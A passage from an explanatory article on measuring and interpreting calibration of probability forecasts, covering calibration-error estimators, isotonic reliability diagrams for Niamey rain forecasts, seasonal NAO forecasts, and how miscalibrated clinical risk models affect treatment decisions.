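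Part of the difficulty comes from the choice of statistic. The signed gap is a much better test in this simulation because all the errors have the same sign. By the sample-size formula for averages, it would detect the 2% error with 80% power from about 3,900 forecasts and the 10% error from about 150. For 95% power, it would need about 6,400 and 250. The advantage would disappear if the curve crossed the diagonal and the errors cancelled.

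### New outcomes for 176 real classifiers

The curves in Berta and colleagues' benchmark are closer to those of real models, because they do not have to follow a simple formula. The benchmark covers 176 classifiers, with eight kinds of model for each of 22 two-class tabular datasets, such as bank-marketing records. For each classifier, Berta and colleagues gave up to 10,000 predictions and outcomes to TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, which learned a flexible calibration curve from them. They then replaced the real outcomes in a separate test set with random ones drawn from this curve, three times, so the learned curve is the true curve for the artificial records. The median true ECE was 0.012, below the noise floor of about 0.019 for 4,000 evenly spread forecasts in 15 bins.

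Estimators that fitted a curve and measured its distance from the diagonal on the same evaluation data were mostly too high. In the main text, most of them overestimated the absolute error in 69 to 98% of draws. Cross-validated estimators, which fit a correction on four fifths of the data and evaluate it on the remaining fifth, overestimated it in 13 to 34%. The detailed results in the appendix are slightly different, at 72 to 98% for the first group, apart from one estimator at 41%, and 6 to 27% for the cross-validated group. In those results, the ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins overestimated the error in 88% of draws, and its median was 1.33 times the true error.

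The cross-validated estimators can manage with a crude correction because, for the absolute error, they use it only to choose a sign. If the correction lowers a prediction p, the estimator counts p − Y for that forecast, and if the correction raises it, the estimator counts Y − p. Take A's forecasts of 80%, after which it rains on 70% of days. Suppose the correction lowers them, no matter whether to 79% or to 30%. The estimator then counts −0.2 on rainy days and +0.8 on dry ones, and the average is

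$$0.7 \times (-0.2) + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.1,$$

which is exactly the true error. If the correction raises the forecasts instead, the average is −0.1. Mistakes about the side of the diagonal are most likely where the curve runs close to it, and there they cost little.

A poor correction distorts the estimate of the squared error more, because this estimate is the improvement in the Brier score. If the true probability is 70%, correcting a forecast of 80% to 70% gives an estimate of 0.01. Correcting it to 79% gives only 0.0019, and correcting it to 30% gives −0.15.

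The same reasoning explains the noise floor. A binned ECE in effect takes the sign for each bin from the outcomes in that bin, so no bin can contribute a negative amount, even if the forecaster is calibrated. When the sign comes from other data, a calibrated forecaster's contributions average zero. However, the estimate is then biased downward for miscalibrated forecasters, because a wrong sign can only lower its expected value. Sampling noise can also make the total negative, as it did for V-ECE in 83 of the 528 binary draws. Berta and colleagues report zero in such cases, meaning that miscalibration is not detectable in the data.

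No estimator of the absolute error is unbiased in every case. Berta and colleagues show this for a forecaster who always says 50% when the true frequency of rain is θ. The average of any estimate from n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, but the true ECE, |θ − 0.5|, is not, because it has a kink at θ = 0.5. The signed gap, 0.5 − θ, is a polynomial, and the observed gap estimates it without bias. The squared error is also a polynomial, so subtracting the expected noise can work well for it. In the benchmark, an estimator of this kind overestimated the squared error in 45% of draws, close to the ideal of half.

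Overestimates matter less if the aim is to rank models, because noise that raises the scores of all eight models for a dataset by similar amounts doesn't change their order. For the absolute error, the best estimators that reuse the evaluation data ranked the binary classifiers better than V-ECE did, with a rank correlation a little over 0.1 higher.

Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the curves they treat as true are the output of a fitted model. Noise in the fit may have made these curves rougher and harder to recover than the real ones. Other kinds of models or data may also be miscalibrated in other ways. Many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, so the results mostly describe small calibration errors, for which every estimator is least accurate.

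### How many patients a clinical validation needs

Clinical researchers have to choose a sample size before they check a risk model on new patients, and they have often relied on rules of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or diabetes, using the records of over two million British patients. They took the results from the full data as the truth, then drew 10,000 samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events. They recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

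For three of the models, 100 events were enough to assess calibration accurately. The other three were harder to assess, including the women's version of QRISK2, which predicts cardiovascular disease. In the full data, this model overestimated the higher risks. Even samples with 1,000 events, or about 27,000 women, did not fully capture the size of that error. Few women have a high predicted risk, so most of the sample provides little information about that end of the curve.

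In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated studies that follow these rules and found that the results were often imprecise. One example was a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. With 461 patients, about 100 of them with a clot, the 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide on average. Even if the model was perfectly calibrated, a typical interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.25. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 would take 2,430 patients. For the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), an interval 0.2 wide on a logarithmic scale would take 1,379 patients. Like the signed gap, O/E shows the direction of the average error, since it is above 1 when predictions are too low on average and below 1 when they are too high.

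A calibration curve estimated from too few patients can show serious miscalibration in a model that has none. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, using a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, with about 43 events per study. At predicted risks below 5%, the estimated curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%.

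Riley and colleagues then calculated how many patients a useful study would need. An interval 0.22 wide for the O/E ratio requires 423 patients and estimates the average risk to within about five percentage points. For the slope, an interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients and one 0.2 wide requires 2,137. They also simulated the spread of the curves at several sample sizes.

| Patients | Events | Reason for this size | Spread of the curves in most regions |
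|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | Rule of thumb | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | Stricter rule of thumb | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | Slope interval 0.3 wide | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | Slope interval 0.2 wide | 5 to 10 points |

Riley and colleagues consider 949 patients a sensible target, since more than doubling the number only slightly narrows the spread of the curves. They advise researchers to draw the same kind of plot before a study begins, using 100 or 200 simulated curves at the planned sample size. They also advise looking most closely at the risks where doctors would change the treatment.

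At these levels of precision, estimating whether predictions are too high or too low on average takes the fewest patients, estimating the slope takes more, and estimating the curve takes the most. Every patient helps to estimate the average, whatever their predicted risk. The slope depends on differences between patients with low and high predictions, and the curve requires enough patients in every range of risk. A sample of 423 patients is enough to detect whether predictions are too high or too low by more than about five points on average. With 949 patients, the estimated curve of a perfectly calibrated model can still be off by several points in any one region.

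Whether the average or the slope needs more patients depends on the precision one wants. The text of Riley and colleagues' article gives the width of the O/E interval as 0.22, but the code printed in the article uses 0.12. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error of the logarithm of O/E as √((1 − φ)/(Nφ)) for N patients and an event rate of φ. With 423 patients and a rate of 0.43, the standard error is 0.056 and the interval is 3.92 times as wide, or 0.22, so the text is right. A width of 0.12 would take about 1,415 patients, more than the 949 needed for the slope.

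The range of the predictions also matters. In Snell and colleagues' simulations with a very narrow range, the interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events, but the narrow range had little effect on the precision of the average.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also criticize these calculations for treating the model's performance as known. For example, a planner has to enter a single value for the slope, but the study would be unnecessary if that value were known. Their method replaces each fixed value with a probability distribution and simulates many possible studies. The planner can then choose a sample size that gives a narrow enough interval with a probability of, say, 90%, and not only on average.

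They applied the method to the same covid-19 model and also considered the aim of finding out whether using the model would do more good than treating everyone or no one. This required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. A study can therefore be large enough to support a decision to use a model but too small to show the shape of its miscalibration.

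## Weather forecasts: shapes drawn from real and often short records

A meteorologist who checks daily rain forecasts for one city and one season has only as many days of data as the season lasts. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) compared four methods of forecasting the next day's rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016. The preprint lists 86 forecasts per method, but the data in Dimitriadis and Jordan's (2022) software package, *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, contain 92, one for each day. With so few forecasts, the shape of the diagram can change when an analyst changes only the bins.

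### Four methods for one city

For ENS, ECMWF runs its weather model 52 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the forecast is the share of runs with rain. EMOS is a statistically corrected version of ENS. The EPC forecast is the share of past years in which it rained around the same date, regardless of the current weather. Logistic, which also uses no weather model, is a regression on the rain that fell one and two days earlier in other places, including areas to the east, where many of Niamey's rain systems come from.

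Over the seven rainy seasons from 2011 to 2017, ENS's forecasts were too extreme. ENS often gave a 100% chance of rain, but rain followed only about three quarters of those forecasts, and it followed low forecasts more often than predicted. EPC's curve lay almost on the diagonal, but its forecasts only ranged from about 25% to 65%. Logistic was about as well calibrated as EPC and separated wet days from dry ones better. EMOS's curve was irregular but much closer to the diagonal than ENS's.

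### Nine, ten or eleven bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the 2016 diagram for EMOS with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different curves. The ten-bin curve spikes sharply upward at a forecast of about 25%. Someone who saw only that diagram might conclude that EMOS badly underestimates the chance of rain on fairly dry days.

Going from ten bins to nine or eleven moves the edges of the bin that contains 25% by only two or three percentage points. But each of the ten bins holds only about nine forecasts on average, and some hold fewer. If a bin holds three forecasts and it rained after two of them, the point is at 67%. If a small shift brings in three more forecasts, all followed by dry days, the point drops to 33%.

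Equal-count bins don't solve the problem when forecasts repeat. ENS forecasts can take only 53 values, so equal forecasts often fall on the boundary between two bins, and the diagram depends on which bin the analyst puts them in. The reliability term of the Brier score is unstable for the same reasons, sometimes even in large datasets.

With m equal-count bins and n forecasts that never repeat, the variance of the estimated frequencies is proportional to m/n, and the squared error from averaging over a range of forecasts is proportional to 1/m². The two balance when m is proportional to the cube root of n, which is 4.5 for 92 forecasts. Ignoring constants, this suggests four or five bins for Niamey instead of ten.

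### Pooling adjacent violators

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by assuming that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of rain. They then use isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared distance from the outcomes. Ten invented forecasts are enough to show how the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm computes this curve.

| Forecast (%) | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
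|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm sorts the forecasts and starts with each day as its own group, so every group has a frequency of 0 or 1. It then looks for neighbouring groups in which the frequency falls:

1. The 15% day was wet and the 25% day was dry. The frequency falls from 1 to 0, so the algorithm pools the two days, which gives 1/2.
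2. The 35% day was dry, and 0 is below 1/2. Adding this day to the group gives 1/3.
3. The 55% day was wet and the 65% day was dry, so they also form a group with a frequency of 1/2.
4. That is below the frequency of 1 on the 45% day. Adding the 45% day gives 2/3.

The observed frequencies no longer fall from one group to the next, so the algorithm stops. In the diagram, each pooled group is a horizontal segment at the height of its observed frequency. The segments are in effect bins, but the data determine their number and edges.

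For ENS in 2016, the curve is flat at 12.5% for forecasts from 17% to 38%, and at 48.1% for those from 40% to 81%. It is below the diagonal over most of this range, so the forecasts there were too high. But the evidence is weak. The smallest counts that give these frequencies are 1 wet day in 8 and 13 in 27. If those are the actual counts, and the average forecast is in the middle of each range, a calibrated forecaster would see 1 wet day or fewer in the first group about 30% of the time, and 13 or fewer in the second about 13% of the time. The lower segment also conflicts with the seven-season record, in which it rained more often than low forecasts predicted.

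In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that isotonic regression estimated the true curve more accurately than binning at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly horizontal and a very small number of bins did slightly better. If forecasts never repeat, though, the typical error of isotonic regression shrinks only with the cube root of the number of forecasts. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many forecasts, which for Niamey means eight rainy seasons instead of one.

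### What the assumption rules out

Isotonic regression cannot fit a curve that falls, so it cannot recover the curve of the earlier forecaster whose 20% forecasts preceded rain 60% of the time and whose other forecasts were exactly right. That curve falls from 60% to 40% between forecasts of 20% and 40%. PAV would pool the two groups and estimate a 50% chance of rain for both, no matter how long the record is. The ECE computed from the PAV curve would still be 0.10, but a quarter of it would come from the 40% forecasts, which had no error.

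Dimitriadis and colleagues consider it natural to assume that the curve never falls, because practitioners usually dismiss falling curves as artefacts. The assumption also excludes the rapidly swinging curves that no test can detect. The error is the forecast minus the frequency, so if the frequency never falls, the error cannot rise faster than the forecast. Forecasts can therefore go from ten points too low to ten points too high only over a range of at least 20 points, as A's do between 40% and 60%. A non-decreasing curve has room for only a few such swings.

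### A miscalibration term without bins

The recalibrated forecasts also give a new version of Murphy's split. Let S be the Brier score of the original forecasts, S_C the score after PAV recalibration, and S_R the score of a forecaster who gives the overall frequency of rain every day. Then

$$S = \underbrace{(S - S_C)}_{\text{MCB}} - \underbrace{(S_R - S_C)}_{\text{DSC}} + \underbrace{S_R}_{\text{UNC}}.$$

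The miscalibration term (MCB) is how much recalibration would have improved the score. DSC measures discrimination, and UNC is the uncertainty term from before. In the ten-day example, S is 0.193 and S_C is 0.133, so MCB is 0.059. If forecasts repeat and the observed frequencies never fall, MCB equals Murphy's reliability term. Otherwise it can be much larger than the average squared distance between the forecasts and the curve, which is 0.019 here. MCB is larger in this example because the wet days in each pooled group had the lower forecasts.

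MCB can't be negative, and computing it doesn't require choosing bins. But like the reliability term, it doesn't indicate the direction of miscalibration, and it is 0.01 for each of A, B, C and D.

For Niamey in 2016, Dimitriadis and colleagues report a UNC of 0.244 for all four methods, because UNC depends only on how often it rained. The other terms differ between methods. Subtracting MCB from the Brier score gives the score after recalibration.

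| Method | Brier score | Score after recalibration | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| EMOS | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| EPC | 0.234 | 0.212 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| ENS | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.066 | 0.044 |

ENS did worse than a constant forecast of the season's overall frequency of rain, which would have scored 0.244. It did badly because it was poorly calibrated; it discriminated better than EPC and EMOS, and recalibration would have put it ahead of both. The recalibrated scores are optimistic, because PAV is fitted to the same 92 days on which its corrections are scored.

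For the same reason, MCB is above zero on average even for a calibrated forecaster. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% every day and the forecasts are all different but extremely close to 50%. The average MCB is then

$$\frac{0.25}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

or 0.014 for 92 forecasts. The values for EPC, EMOS and Logistic are only slightly higher, so this season provides little evidence that any of the three was miscalibrated, and their order by MCB means little. The value for ENS is nearly five times as high.

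One season can also exaggerate the differences between methods. Logistic's Brier score was 23% lower than ENS's in 2016, but only 11% lower over the seven seasons.

### Two kinds of band

A band around the curve shows how much of its shape could be chance, and there are two kinds, which measure different things. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars, which show how far the observed frequencies would vary if the forecasts were reliable. Dimitriadis and colleagues extend the idea to isotonic curves. Their program draws forecasts at random from the record, with replacement, and generates new outcomes as if every forecast were right, so a 30% forecast has a 30% chance of being followed by rain. It then runs PAV on the artificial record. After 100 repetitions, the middle 90% of the curves at each forecast value form a consistency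 band around the diagonal. Where the real curve leaves the band, a calibrated forecaster would rarely have produced that point.

For a confidence band, the program generates the outcomes from the PAV frequencies instead. The band then surrounds the estimated curve and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the record, so it is the band to use for identifying a shape. To conclude that forecasts are too extreme, one would want the band to lie entirely above the diagonal somewhere on the left and entirely below it somewhere on the right.

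If A, B, C and D each made 92 forecasts, they would use each value 23 times. By the normal approximation, the 90% consistency band would run from about 6% to 34% at a forecast of 20%, and from about 23% to 57% at a forecast of 40%. The forecasters' true frequencies are all ten points from the diagonal, well inside the band, so their diagrams would often look compatible with perfect calibration. A confidence band would show that this isn't proof of good calibration. If it rained after 70% of A's 80% forecasts, the confidence band there would run from about 54% to 86%, which is compatible with good calibration but also with an error of more than 20 points. Each forecaster would need about 260 forecasts for a ten-point error at 40% to reach the edge of the consistency band.

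The consistency band has no width at a forecast of 100%, because a calibrated forecaster who says 100% is never wrong. A single dry day after such a forecast puts the observed frequency outside the band. ENS forecasts were often 100% in 2016, so miscalibration is easier to establish at that value than in the middle of the diagram.

Both bands hold for one forecast value at a time, so with four values a calibrated forecaster has about a 34% chance of falling outside a 90% consistency band at least once. Both also assume that the days are independent or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful for weather that lasts several days. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) constructs confidence bands for the whole curve that are valid at any sample size, provided the curve never falls. These bands can also be used to test the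 null hypothesis that the forecasts are not calibrated well enough. Rejecting that hypothesis supports good calibration, whereas passing the usual test only means that it found no error.

### Winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation

Seasonal forecasts have even shorter records, because each winter adds only one case. The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a variation in the air pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores, affects winter weather across western Europe. In many forecasting systems, the average of all the model runs (the ensemble mean) correlates better with the real NAO than with the individual runs. Meteorologists call this the signal-to-noise paradox, because the real atmosphere seems more predictable than the model's version of it. They measure it with the ratio of predictable components (RPC), which is the ensemble mean's correlation with the real NAO divided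 by its correlation with the individual runs. An RPC above 1 indicates the paradox.

A simple model connects the RPC to the reliability diagram. Let the real NAO index be y = s + ε, where s is the predictable signal and ε is noise. Each model run gives x = βs + η, with its own noise η. If β is below 1, the signal in the forecasts is too weak. With normal distributions, a very large ensemble and total standard deviations σ_y and σ_x,

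$$\text{RPC} = \frac{\sigma_x}{\beta\,\sigma_y}.$$

The index is in the top third of its usual range when it is more than 0.43 standard deviations above its mean. The forecast probability of this event is 50% when the ensemble mean βs equals the model's threshold, 0.43σ_x, so the signal s is 0.43σ_x/β. The real event is then more likely than not if s is above the real threshold, 0.43σ_y, which happens exactly when the RPC is above 1. The curve crosses the diagonal near one third, where the forecasts contain hardly any signal. If it is also above the diagonal at 50%, it is steeper than the diagonal, so the forecasts are too moderate, like C's.

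Suppose the signal and the noise each make up half of the real variance, and the model has the right amount of noise but only half the signal (β = 0.5). The RPC is then 1.58. The event happens 64% of the time when the model forecasts a 50% chance, and only 9% of the time when it forecasts a 20% chance.

Another common check compares the typical error of the ensemble mean with the spread of the runs around it, which should be equal. In this example, the error is 0.79 and the spread is 0.71, which suggests that the forecasts are overconfident, although the diagram shows that their probabilities are too moderate. The checks disagree because the spread depends only on the model's noise, while the diagram also depends on the strength of its signal. They agree if x and y have the same total variance. In this model, a signal that is too weak then comes with noise that is too strong, and both checks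 indicate that the forecasts are too moderate.

For the 31 winters from 1980 to 2010, the RPC was 2.3 for a Met Office system and 1.8 for an ECMWF one. Both systems' reliability curves for the top third were clearly steeper than the diagonal. For the bottom third, the Met Office curve was also steeper, but the ECMWF curve was too uncertain to interpret.

Each ten-point bin in these diagrams held only 3 to 10 winters. With three winters, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of about 0.15 with 31 winters spread over five bins. A record of this length can suggest that a curve is too steep, but it can't show by how much. Even the direction is hard to establish. In the example with an RPC of 1.58, a test of whether the slope is 1 would need about 120 winters to reach 80% power.

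A longer set of ECMWF forecasts, made in retrospect for 109 winters between 1901 and 2010, gave a different result. The slope for the top third was still above 1, but the interval around it included 1. The slope for the bottom third was clearly below 1. Judging by the 31 recent winters, the probabilities should be pushed further from one third, but doing so would have made the bottom-third forecasts worse over the whole century.

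Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, found a similar contrast in forecasts up to 46 days ahead. They first used 100 model runs for each of 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020. The daily NAO forecasts were generally reliable within the sampling uncertainty, but the RPC was unusually high at some lead times, where the correlations, spreads and variances formed combinations that are impossible in a very long record. Chance must therefore have played a part. The evidence for a high RPC was stronger in winter averages over days 16 to 45, where it was about 1.5. But in a larger set of ten runs for each of 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, the daily forecasts were well calibrated and the RPC was about 1 at all of these lead times.

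## Clinical risk models: what each shape does to decisions

Clinical validations often include thousands of patients, so they can show the shape of a calibration curve more clearly than data from one rainy season or 31 winters can. The shape matters because doctors commonly act on a predicted risk only if it reaches a threshold. In the UK, the traditional threshold for starting treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease was a 20% risk over ten years. An error in the predicted risk changes the treatment decision only if it moves a patient across the threshold, leading to unnecessary or missed treatment.

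### From a calibration error to a wrong decision

A threshold implies how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each useful one. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, explain that at 20%, one true positive (a treated patient who has the event) is worth four false positives. Net benefit puts both on one scale. With threshold t and N patients,

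$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Treating a patient whose true risk is r therefore adds (r − t)/(1 − t) on average, before dividing by N. This is positive only if r is above the threshold t.

Suppose A, B, C and D are risk models with the same predictions and event frequencies as before, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches the threshold.

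| Predictions are | Threshold 15% | Threshold 25% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: too extreme | No mistake | Too few treated | Too many treated | No mistake |
| B: too low | No mistake | Too few treated | No mistake | Too few treated |
| C: too moderate | Too many treated | No mistake | No mistake | Too few treated |
| D: too high | Too many treated | No mistake | Too many treated | No mistake |

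All four have the same ECE, but at any threshold B can only lead to too little treatment and D only to too much. With A and C, the direction of the mistake depends on whether the threshold is below or above 50%, where their curves cross the diagonal.

Such mistakes can make using a model worse than having none. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains that if predicted risks are too high, using the model can be worse than treating nobody at thresholds above the overall event rate. If they are too low, it can be worse than treating everybody at thresholds below that rate. At a threshold of 75%, D is worse than treating nobody. Doctors treat only the quarter of patients with a predicted risk of 80%, of whom 70% have the event, so the net benefit is 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.05, compared with zero for treating nobody.

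Some researchers call miscalibration harmful only if the model does worse than one of these two simple policies. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues also count cases in which the model beats both policies but would do substantially better after correction. Their definition seems more useful because the alternative to a miscalibrated model is often the same model with corrected risks. Miscalibration can matter less when comparing two models. In the data behind *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration in some groups of patients lowered each model's net benefit but hardly changed the differences between models with similar errors.

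### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues define four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. For each level, the last column lists the errors described in earlier sections that a check at that level would miss.

| Level | Requirement | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The mean prediction equals the overall event rate | A, C and E |
| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | E |
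| Moderate | The event rate equals the prediction at every predicted risk | Opposite errors in two groups, such as B and D pooled |
| Strong | The event rate equals the prediction for every combination of predictor values | Opposite errors in groups that the predictors do not distinguish |

Checking only the mean predictions of a model of complications after surgery would miss its miscalibration on some outcomes. *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability of a multitask perioperative prediction model'* (2026) gives calibration intercepts between 0.003 and 0.023 for all outcomes, so the mean predictions were almost right. The slopes for deaths in hospital were close to 1, but the slopes for acute kidney injury and one other complication were as low as 0.477, so the predictions for these two were much too extreme.

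Weak calibration on the patients used to develop a model is not evidence that the model is good, because standard logistic regression automatically produces an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 there. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues left a strong interaction between two predictors out of the model. The intercept and slope were still perfect on the development data, but the flexible calibration curve deviated from the diagonal.

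A moderately calibrated model has a net benefit at least as high as that of either simple policy. Every group it treats has an event rate equal to its prediction, which is at least t, so treating that group cannot reduce the net benefit. Every untreated group has an event rate below t, so treating it would reduce the net benefit. Weak calibration does not guarantee this. E is weakly calibrated, but as with D, only 70% of the patients with an 80% prediction have the event. At a threshold of 75%, E's net benefit is therefore also −0.05.

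Strong calibration would allow even better decisions, but nobody can realistically achieve or check it. In the simulations, four predictors with three values each gave 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so their event rate was either 0% or 100%. The points were still off the diagonal with 10,000 patients for development and 10,000 for validation. The results were nearly perfect only with 10 million patients for each. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for moderate calibration.

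### Risks that are too high throughout

NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, adapted the American Framingham equation for cardiovascular risk. In *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, Collins and Altman (2012) used data on two million patients to compare this version with QRISK2-2011, a model developed from British records. QRISK2 was well calibrated except in the tenth of patients with the highest predictions. NICE Framingham overestimated risk by about five percentage points for men of all ages from 35 to 74.

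The table shows how many of every 1,000 men in this age group each model would select for treatment. Fifty-four of every 1,000 had a recorded event.

| Model and threshold | Men selected | Selected men with an event |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 at 20% | 110 | 18 |
| NICE Framingham at 20% | 206 | 27 |
| QRISK2 at 15% | 191 | 27 |
| NICE Framingham at 15% | 322 | 36 |
| QRISK2 at 10% | 309 | 38 |

At a 20% risk threshold, NICE Framingham selects nearly twice as many men as QRISK2. With either model, fewer than 20% of the selected men had an event, but the counts appear to include only events during the available follow-up, a median of less than six years.

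NICE Framingham gives almost the same numbers at a 20% threshold as QRISK2 does at 15%. If every prediction is five points too high, a 20% threshold on predicted risk is a 15% threshold on true risk. All men with a true risk between 15% and 20% move into the treated group, and nobody moves out of it. Judging by QRISK2's predictions, that range contains 191 − 110 = 81 men per 1,000.

If those 81 men have an average risk of 17.5%, treating them reduces the net benefit by 81 × (0.20 − 0.175)/0.80, or about 2.5 true positives per 1,000 men. Collins and Altman, who allowed for incomplete follow-up, estimated QRISK2's total advantage at five per 1,000. By this rough calculation, the upward shift accounts for about half of that advantage, and the rest presumably comes from QRISK2's better discrimination.

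The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a patient who has the event received a higher prediction than one who does not. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues used this comparison as an example of a well-calibrated model being more useful than one with a higher AUC, citing 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But the first figure is for men and the second is for women. NICE Framingham's AUC among men was 0.750 and QRISK2's among women was 0.802, so NICE Framingham had a lower AUC in both sexes, as well as worse calibration. The example still shows how many extra men a five-point shift can bring into treatment, but not that calibration outweighed discrimination.

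The error for women had a different shape. Their observed risk rose with age along a curve, while the predictions rose in a straight line, so subtracting a constant would not have fully corrected them. Errors can also change direction over time. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* compared QRISK2 with risks estimated from another British database. On average, QRISK2's predictions were 3.2 points too low in 1998–2001 and 2.2 points too high in 2006–2010.

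### Risks that are too high and too extreme

The coronary artery disease model mentioned earlier had two faults, an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. It predicts whether angiography, an invasive X-ray examination, will find a coronary artery narrowed by at least half. *External validation and extension of a diagnostic model for obstructive coronary artery disease* (Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease.

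The predictions ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, but the observed proportions ranged only from 5% to 75%. The curve therefore starts slightly above the diagonal, crosses it, and ends about 25 points below it. The intercept of −1.04 means that the odds of disease were typically about a third of the predicted odds, since e^−1.04 is 0.35. The slope of 0.63 means that differences between patients in predicted log-odds should have been only 63% as large.

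The two faults add up at high predictions and partly cancel at low ones. European guidelines advised doctors to send patients with a high probability of disease directly to angiography, and to do no further tests on those with a low probability. The Innsbruck error would therefore have led mainly to too many invasive examinations.

Edlinger and colleagues re-estimated the model's coefficients, and nearly all shrank considerably. The highest prediction fell to about 85%, and the new curve was closer to the diagonal. The AUC rose only from 0.69 to 0.70, so the improvement was mostly in the size of the predictions, not the ranking of patients. But they used the same patients to re-estimate the coefficients and to draw the new curve, so the curve does not show how well the corrected model would perform elsewhere.

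A simpler correction might not have been enough. Van Calster and colleagues point out that shifting the intercept corrects only the mean predicted risk. Adjusting the slope as well gives weak calibration, but moderate calibration only if all the coefficients were wrong by the same factor. In Innsbruck, the effects of sex and chest pain still differed significantly from those in the original model.

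### From shape to cause, and back

Some causes of miscalibration have predictable effects on the curve. If a disease is less common in a new hospital but the predictors work in the same way, the model's log-odds are all too high by the same amount. Suppose a prediction of 20% should now be 10%. The shift in log-odds is 0.81, so a prediction of 50% should be 31%.

Overfitting makes predictions too extreme, because a model developed on too few patients fits chance patterns as well as real effects. In Van Calster and colleagues' simulations, a model developed on 100 patients had a slope of 0.80 on 10,000 other patients, while one developed on 10,000 had a slope of 1.00. Statisticians counter overfitting by shrinking the coefficients towards zero, but too much shrinkage makes predictions too moderate. If the coefficients should be multiplied by 0.9 but are multiplied by 0.5, the slope on new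 patients is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

Sometimes the cause of miscalibration is known in advance. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting medium-to-giant coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease* (2026) describes a model trained on data in which a rare complication had been made artificially common. As expected, its predictions were far too high, with 0.054 observed events for every predicted one. Shifting the intercept brought this ratio to 1.00 and reduced the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022, while the calibration slope stayed at 0.94.

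The curve still fell below the diagonal at high predicted risks, despite the low Brier score. Above a threshold of 28%, the model was no better than treating nobody. There is probably little evidence at that end of the curve. By the formula given earlier for O/E, the interval for the ratio after the correction (0.50 to 2.00) corresponds to only about eight events, and the interval before the correction to about 15.

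Inferring the cause of miscalibration from its shape is much less reliable. Edlinger and colleagues point to chest pain as the reason for Innsbruck's slope of 0.63. Chest pain multiplied the odds of disease by 7.4 in the original model but by only 1.7 in Innsbruck, where the clinic recorded it more loosely than the original researchers, who had used strict criteria. The slope alone would have suggested overfitting, which is unlikely in a model developed on 5,677 patients with only a handful of predictors.

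The intercept is just as ambiguous. In Innsbruck 44% of patients had the disease, compared with 60% in the most similar development hospitals, a difference that lowers the log-odds by 0.65. The figure for all development patients was only 31%, which would suggest that predictions in Innsbruck should be too low. The weaker effect of chest pain, which 61% of the Innsbruck patients had, lowers the average log-odds by roughly 0.61 × ln(7.4/1.7) = 0.90. The two reductions add up to 1.55, more than the observed shift of 1.04, so the two explanations probably overlap, and we cannot tell from the intercept how much each contributed.

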